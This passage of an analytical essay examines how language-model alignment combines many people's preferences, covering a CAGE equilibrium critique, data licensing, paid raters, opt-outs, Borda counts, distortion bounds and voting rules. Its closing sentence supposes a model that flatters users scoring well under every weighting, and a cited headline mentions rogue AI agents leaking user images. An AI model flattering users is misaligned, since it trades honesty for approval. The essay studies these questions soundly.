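| Two principals, separately | 0.55 | 0.633 |
| Two principals acting as one | 1.31 | 0.787 |
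| Rewards simply added | 6 | 0.998 |

The principals offer so little partly because they pay every time token 1 appears, even though the model would have chosen it half the time anyway. They also free-ride on each other. A lone principal offers 0.44, but each of the two offers 0.27 because the other's offer already makes token 1 more likely.

The principals agree completely here, so an efficient procedure should choose token 1 almost every time. Total surplus, which is the principals' combined value minus the penalty for changing the model, is 3.0 with no incentives, 3.8 in the CAGE equilibrium and 5.3, the maximum, when the rewards are added together. CAGE therefore achieves about a third of the possible gain.

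Truthful schedules in a menu auction would achieve all of it, because the principals could offer different sums for different probabilities of token 1. In CAGE, they can only attach an incentive to each token. CAGE calls the objectives principals and subtracts their incentives, but that is not enough for the efficiency theorem to apply.

The example also shows errors in the paper's theory. Chen and colleagues state that the equilibrium maximises the user's weighted scores minus two penalties. In the two-token game, that formula peaks at 0.609, the answer for a single principal, but the only equilibrium is at 0.633. Their proof treats as constant a term that varies with the probabilities. Their proof that the equilibrium is unique assumes that the principals maximise their combined gain, which would give 0.787. The general claims are therefore not established. The experiments don't rely on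 these proofs, because the program calculates the best replies directly.

In the main experiment, Alpaca-7B, a small language model, answered 1,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Chen and colleagues measured the quality and range of each method's trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness. CAGE scored 261, and the best of three other methods scored 114. On a measure of how well the answers matched the user's weights, CAGE scored 0.795 against 0.513. These are gains of 129 and 55 per cent, not the "more than 200%" and "more than 150%" stated in the paper's text. With a larger version of Alpaca, the gains were 36 and 15 per cent.

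The results were much closer in a test that added a third objective, humour. CAGE scored 7.26 for its range of trade-offs, compared with 7.17 for GenARM, which adds up the signals from separate reward models. CAGE did worse than GenARM when only harmlessness and humour counted. It was also slower, taking 67 seconds per prompt compared with GenARM's 22.

So CAGE can work well in practice even though its equilibrium is inefficient in theory. This may be because reward models make mistakes, and weak incentives keep the language model from following those mistakes too far. The experiments can't settle this, because they don't compare CAGE with plain addition of the same rewards at the same $\tau$.

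For groups of people who share a model, the larger problem is that nobody pays. Suppose the cancer centre values token 1 at 3, the emergency hospital values token 2 at 3, and each has a program that chooses incentives for it. If both report honestly, each token has a probability of 0.5. If the cancer centre claims a value of 6, the probability of token 1 rises to 0.71. Its program offers larger incentives, but the centre doesn't pay for them, so it gains by exaggerating, as it does with free scores. A designer could prevent this by deducting the incentives from real money or from a fixed budget of credits.

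### Selling data to the developer

Firms that supply training data are in the position of the sellers in Boultzis, whose bids are the prices they ask.

Suppose a developer needs ten batches of expert comparisons, and either of two firms can supply $q$ batches at a cost of $q^2$ thousand dollars. If one firm supplies all ten, it spends 100 thousand. If they supply five each, they spend 25 thousand each, or 50 thousand in total. In the truthful equilibrium of Boultzis, they split the order equally and charge 15 thousand a batch. Each firm makes a profit of 50 thousand, which is the amount its participation saves in total supply costs.

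This outcome is efficient, but only in the sense that the right firms do the work. Their prices reflect what the data costs to produce, not whether the firms or anyone else would like the model to give long answers.

Real licensing deals look similar. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that the magazine publisher is the latest to license its content to Meta for several years. Meta's three-year deal with News Corp is worth up to $50 million a year. An executive at another partner, People Inc., called its agreement an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* that OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year.

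A flat fee doesn't depend on what the model does with the articles, so it gives the publisher no influence over the model's behaviour. The deals are also no longer mainly about shaping models. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 such deals, explains why training is becoming a smaller part of them.

*Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes a newer scheme that pays publishers according to how much of their content an AI product uses and whether the product credits them. Using an article to check a fact might earn its publisher less than other uses.

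Publishers could turn such a scheme into a way of paying for influence. Suppose a newspaper charged a developer less for every answer that named the newspaper as its source. The discount would cost the newspaper money, benefit the developer, and depend on how the model answered. It would have all the properties of a payment in a menu auction, even though the developer would still be paying the newspaper.

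### Raters on the payroll

Professional raters work for the developer, usually through another company, and follow the developer's instructions. They produce much more feedback than ordinary users, but that doesn't necessarily give them more influence.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people hired to train AI, follows a former journalist it calls Katya. She found work through Mercor, which says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. On her first project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Managers called the AI company only "the client" and never told her whose model she was training. The project stopped after two days, and Mercor cancelled it soon afterwards.

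Katya's next job was to judge chatbot conversations against criteria such as whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Many users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Their tastes may well have differed from Katya's, and both may have differed from the client's, but the client had chosen the criteria.

In common agency terms, the developer is the principal here and the rater is the agent. The developer pays the rater for effort and obedience. A rater who prefers short answers but has been told to reward trial evidence is supposed to choose a long answer that includes it, and may lose the work by refusing. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on data workers in the United States, describes low wages, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and a lack of control over the work.

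Paid ratings therefore can't show how strongly raters feel about the model. They can still represent users quite well if the developer writes its criteria with users in mind, but that depends on the developer's judgement, which raters have little power to correct.

### Opting out

A lobby can withhold its money if it dislikes what a legislator plans to do. Users of AI models can withhold their data, but they usually have to opt out. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) explains how to opt out for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI.

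The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) notes that turning off OpenAI's training setting doesn't affect data the company has already used. Some users also say they found the setting switched back on, though OpenAI says it respects their choice. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, so a hospital with a business account may have no influence through its chats, however much it depends on the model.

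Withholding data also tends to move the model away from what the person who withholds it wants. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer short answers, 40 per cent prefer long ones, and each rater submits the same number of comparisons. Short answers then have a lead of 0.4 points. If a third of the people who prefer short answers opt out, perhaps because they care more about privacy, the two groups are equal in size and the lead disappears.

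A lobby that withholds money also gives up influence, but the legislator loses the money and may change course to get it back. A developer with a billion other users loses almost nothing when one user withholds data. The threat to withhold data matters only if many people make it together and say what would change their minds.

Publishers are better placed to do this than users, because there are fewer of them and each has more to withhold. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that more than 40 organisations have joined a group that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. Tobitt reports that more than 30 local newspaper companies in the United States have sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company.

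The two data firms in the example could earn more by acting together. When they compete, they charge the developer $150,000 for ten batches. If the developer's only other source charges $35,000 a batch, the firms could jointly demand up to $350,000. But they would gain a say over the model only if they accepted a lower price in return for changes to it.

### Cancelling a subscription

A customer who pays for a model and might cancel is in a stronger position than one who only rates it. The fee costs the customer money and benefits the provider, and the customer will stop paying if the model gets too much worse. Suppose the cancer centre values long answers at 10 thousand dollars, medium ones at 4 thousand and short ones at nothing. It pays a fee of 3 thousand and will cancel if the provider switches to short answers. In effect, the centre offers the provider 3 thousand dollars for long or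 medium answers and nothing for short ones.

This gives the provider a reason to avoid short answers, but no reason to prefer long answers to medium ones. In a truthful schedule that left the centre with a net gain of 2, the fee would be 8 for long answers and 2 for medium ones. The provider can't learn this difference of 6 from the flat fee, but needs it to find the option with the largest surplus. The provider could learn from ratings that the centre prefers long answers, but not by how much. The centre could show how much by agreeing to pay a different fee for each kind of answer.

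## What counts as an efficient outcome?

Positions on feedback and payment often assume different standards of efficiency, so two people can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is efficient. Dixit and colleagues use Pareto efficiency, while Bernheim and Whinston use total surplus in dollars. Sun and colleagues count every member of a group equally, and the telescope scheme is meant to reach an outcome in the core. Conitzer and colleagues would judge a training method by general principles, such as never ranking a response above one that everybody prefers.

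### Pareto efficiency rules out very little

Suppose the cancer centre and the emergency hospital each have 200 staff who use the shared model. Each person's benefit is a number from 0 to 10, and each number means the same amount of benefit for everyone.

| Training | Benefit per person, cancer centre | Benefit per person, emergency hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 10 | 0 |
| Medium answers | 7 | 7 |
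| Short answers | 0 | 10 |

If the hospitals can't pay each other, all three options are Pareto efficient, because any switch hurts one of them. This includes long answers, which the provider would choose if it trained the model to please the cancer centre alone. Similarly, if a single user has a unique favourite among all the models a provider could train, that model is Pareto efficient even if a billion other users dislike it, because any change would make that user worse off.

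Pareto efficiency excludes some bad outcomes that standard training doesn't always avoid. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 proof that a reward model can score a response below another even though every rater prefers it. This can't happen if the developer has plenty of data and can give each response its own score, but a real reward model computes all its scores from one set of parameters. In the proof, the model adds up weighted features of each response, and the weights that best fit the comparisons as a whole can put two responses in the wrong order even when raters agree unanimously on which is better. Raters will seldom be unanimous, but every standard voting rule avoids this error when they are.

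*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as competing objectives and aims for Pareto-optimal models. In the example, all three options would qualify, so the provider would still have to choose among them.

### Three sets of weights

One way to choose is to add up everyone's benefits, which requires a weight for each person. Suppose the cancer centre is rich and would pay 4 dollars per person for each point of benefit, while the emergency hospital would pay 1 dollar. Suppose also that the emergency hospital's staff submit 3,000 ratings and the cancer centre's submit 1,000.

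| Weighting | Cancer centre's weight | Emergency hospital's weight | Long | Medium | Short | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By payment | 4 | 1 | 40 | 35 | 10 | Long |
| By head | 1 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 10 | Medium |
| By ratings submitted | 1 | 3 | 10 | 28 | 30 | Short |

Weighting by payment gives the total surplus in dollars, which a menu auction maximises when utility is quasilinear. Money is a common unit that outsiders can observe, but this weighting counts the staff of the poorer hospital a quarter as much as the others.

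*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues for giving each person equal weight. People's comparisons between responses depend only on the differences between their scores, so adding a constant to all of one person's scores shouldn't change how a sensible method of combining scores ranks the responses. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum meets this requirement. Training for the worst-off person fails it, because adding ten points to all of somebody's scores can change who is worst off. The argument doesn't determine the weights, but the paper takes equal weights as the natural choice because unequal ones would need a strong justification.

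RLHF weights people by ratings by default, because training counts each comparison once. Rawat points out that if the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model doesn't reflect society's preferences. People who rate more may care more, or they may have more spare time. A provider that knows who submitted each comparison can fairly easily weight by head instead, by giving each person's comparisons the same total weight.

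### What pooled comparisons reveal

However, equal weights don't give the provider the numbers in the first table. Suppose each hospital submits 1,000 comparisons and its staff always pick the answer they value more. Each kind of answer then wins half of its comparisons against each of the others, so the reward model scores all three equally. Medium answers are the best by head, but the comparisons would be the same if medium answers were worth 1 to everyone instead of 7.

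Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that RLHF uses the Borda count when ratings depend on something the reward model doesn't see, such as who gave them. The fitted scores rank responses by this count, which is a response's average chance of beating a rival:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[P(y \succ y')\right]$$

Here $y'$ is a response drawn at random from those that raters compare, and $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The result assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each response.

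If the reward model predicted that a response would win less often, on average, than it does, raising the response's score would improve the fit. So at the best fit, the predicted and actual averages must match. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the responses in the same order. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

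Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 per cent of customers lose 1 when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 per cent gain 10. The average gain per customer is 1.2, but mentioning the grant loses 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

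Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average benefit if opinions vary around each response's average independently and in the same way. Otherwise the two rankings can differ, even if in every pair most raters prefer the response with the higher average. The Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight, which hurts the students who need the grant but also limits the influence of people with extreme views.

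Ranking outcomes by pairwise comparisons can also favour a compromise that nobody wants much. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, three equal groups judge summaries. The first group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But if each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, medium summaries win 50.3 per cent of their comparisons with either alternative, and so rank first.

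The result depends on which responses the developer compares. The same paper uses a survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric car. When all four answers appeared equally often in the simulated comparisons, the Borda count ranked the third answer first, although it wasn't the favourite of any of the three political groups. A modest change in how often each answer appeared produced a different winner, whereas the average over users doesn't depend on how often each answer appears.

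A developer can at least detect that raters disagreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Their data mixed comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, without labelling which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score 25 per cent of the time. Judging each response by the bottom of its range cut this to 13 per cent in the better of two versions, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This is a different standard, because it gives most weight to the least favourable view of each response.

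### How much benefit can ratings lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a number on the loss. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and follows the Bradley–Terry formula, picking $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ are the user's utilities for the two responses, and $\beta$ now measures how reliably users pick the response they value more. When $\beta$ is 5, a user picks a response worth 0.6 over one worth 0.4 about 73 per cent of the time, and a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time.

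The inconsistency helps, because people make more mistakes when they care less. Divide the benefits in the hospital example by 10 and set $\beta$ to 5. Cancer centre staff only mildly prefer long answers to medium ones, so they pick medium 18 per cent of the time. Emergency staff pick medium over long 97 per cent of the time. If both groups submit the same number of comparisons, medium answers win 58 per cent of comparisons with long ones and 58 per cent with short ones. RLHF now ranks medium answers first, as weighting by head would.

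Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility that the trained model achieves:

$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\mathcal{D}}\ \frac{\max_{\pi} U(\pi)}{U(\hat{\pi})}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of users, $U(\pi)$ is their average utility from model $\pi$, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the model the method produces from unlimited comparisons. $\sup$ means the largest value the ratio can approach over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that some population could get only a quarter of the average utility that was possible. Each user counts equally in the average and supplies the same number of comparisons.

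Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose about 2.5 per cent of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. With $\beta$ at 5, the few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel out, and every pair of responses splits the raters evenly. A's average utility is about 0.025, against 0.010 for the others, but nothing in the data distinguishes A from them. If there are many responses, a method can do little better than guess. Gölz and colleagues used this construction to prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

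$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Nash learning from human feedback compares responses instead of scoring them. It searches for a model whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other model equally close to the starting model. The result may be a mixture of responses, so the method also works when majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

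The proof relies on the shape of $\sigma$, which is steepest at zero, where its slope is $L = 1/4$. Let $\ell = (\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2})/\beta$ be its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues show that model $\pi$ can win against model $\pi'$ with a probability of at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \beta\,\big(L\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi')\big)$$

Let $\pi$ be the Nash model and $\pi'$ the model with the highest average utility. The Nash model wins at least half the time, so the bracket can't be negative. The average utility of $\pi'$ is therefore at most $L/\ell$ times that of $\pi$, and $L/\ell$ equals the limit above.

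| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest distortion any method can guarantee, achieved by Nash learning | 1.08 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Upper bound for RLHF with no penalty for leaving the starting model | 1.2 | 6.4 | 25 |

For large $\beta$, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about $\beta$, twice the minimum. If training also limits how far the model may move from its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. In the example that shows this, raters compare responses A and B almost entirely with a third response, C, which the starting model hardly ever writes. Because a tiny minority loves B, B beats C slightly more often than A does, although A is worth far more on average. The trained model has to stay close to the starting model, so it can't switch to C, and it produces B instead of A.

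Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting model writes. They study a version of RLHF that caps the rewards. In a representative case, its distortion is roughly proportional to $\beta B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model writes it. With no mismatch, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. A provider can reduce the mismatch by having raters compare the starting model's own responses, so the result seems a fairly strong defence of RLHF against the charge that it fails whenever users disagree.

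An outcome that is good on average can still be bad for some group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the model treat users differently according to the groups they belong to, which may overlap. They compare each group's utility with what it would get from the best single policy for that group, which avoids weighing one group against another. Their method meets the same worst-case limit for every group at once, using one comparison per user.

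Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population. It was 1.12 when a coffee was chosen at random, so training for everyone at once left some group worse off than no training. The researchers picked the groups partly by looking at a tenth of the data, so the gap may be smaller for other groups. In the hospital example, a model that could give long answers to one hospital and short ones to the other would be the best choice under all three weightings.

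### Better evidence about strength of preference

One comparison per person can't distinguish indifference from an even split between people with strong opposite views. It helps if the provider repeats the comparison later, because indifferent people will contradict themselves about half the time, while those with strong views almost never will.

Halpern and colleagues cite several results along these lines. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. Response times also partly indicate how much a rater cares. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for asking about three responses at a time.

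Feedback can show how strongly people prefer an outcome only if some assumption makes their preferences comparable. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 and that everyone has the same $\beta$, which sets how consistently choices follow utilities. In effect, this measures strength of preference relative to the inconsistency in a person's choices, whereas an auction measures it in dollars. Careless raters therefore count for less, much as bidders with little money do in an auction.

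### Judging the procedure instead of the total

Some researchers would rather not add up utilities. Conitzer and colleagues think social choice theory would provide a fairer and more widely accepted way to combine feedback. Their example with 23 raters and three responses shows that the theory doesn't provide a single answer.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
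| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, which gives 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the pairwise majorities, which form a cycle. It discards the narrowest one, for A over B, so B wins.

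Axioms can help us choose among such rules, but Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that some attractive axioms conflict. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and always respects unanimity. If it also satisfies independence, meaning that the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, the rule must be a dictatorship. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson and give up independence.

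Giving it up causes a problem when a language model writes the options. Suppose the model also produces B*, a paraphrase of B that every rater ranks just below B. Adding B* makes B win the Borda count, with 47 points to C's 35. Halpern and colleagues discuss a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the provider has to decide how to measure resemblance.

Nash learning corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. Adding exact copies of an option can't affect this rule's outcome, though adding near-copies can. Nash learning can also handle cycles in majority preferences, which may be common. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of raters grows.

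Another standard is proportional representation. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using voting rules that select several winners, then listing the winning answers in one response. Halpern and colleagues describe a set of reward models whose combined choices match the split among raters, so that a 60 to 40 disagreement leads to a 60 to 40 mix of responses. For a contested political question, this seems better than always giving the majority's answer. It works less well for the hospitals, where an even mix of long and short answers gives each person an average benefit of 5, while medium answers give everyone 7. Judged by average benefits, the proportional outcome there isn't Pareto efficient.

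A provider can also keep the utilities but combine them differently. Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities, so a response worth 2 to everyone scores higher than one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest, even though the averages are equal. Nash welfare requires a zero point for each person's utility, which comparisons can't provide.

### What a common standard would settle

Part of the dispute about feedback and payment is only about what "efficient" means. In the earlier vote between X and Y, the majority chose X, which produced a surplus of 4, when Y would have produced 9. X was still Pareto efficient as long as the groups couldn't pay one another. Two people who agree about what happened may therefore disagree about whether the vote was efficient, if one means Pareto efficiency and the other means the largest total surplus.

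If the standard is total surplus in dollars, payments have the advantage almost by definition, because ratings don't show how much money anyone would give up. Counting each person equally favours neither method in advance, because payments give more weight to wealthier people and ratings reveal too little about how strongly people hold their preferences.

Distortion makes these two errors comparable. Suppose benefits can't be negative and a dollar matters at most $r$ times as much to one person as to another. A procedure that maximises total willingness to pay then gives each person's benefit a weight between 1 and $r$. The chosen option has the largest weighted total, and the weights can inflate a total by a factor of at most $r$, so the option provides at least $1/r$ of the best possible average benefit. With $\beta$ at 10, Nash learning guarantees about a fifth of that best average. Payments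 therefore have a better guarantee than ratings when $r$ is below about 5, and a worse one when it is higher. For the hospital and the clinic with a tenth of its money, $r$ would be about 10 for small payments.

Both guarantees assume that people report honestly, and no standard of efficiency makes them do so. Under any standard, free ratings reward exaggeration, the limit of $1/k$ for $k$ labellers applies to strategyproof methods without payments, and bidders may fail to reach the truthful equilibrium. Feedback also doesn't compensate the people who lose from the outcome.

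People also disagree about whose benefits to count and whether to trust those people's preferences. Patients who neither pay nor rate get no weight under two of the three weightings, and the third, a headcount, includes them only if the provider decides to. If users enjoy flattery, a model that flatters them could do well under all three.
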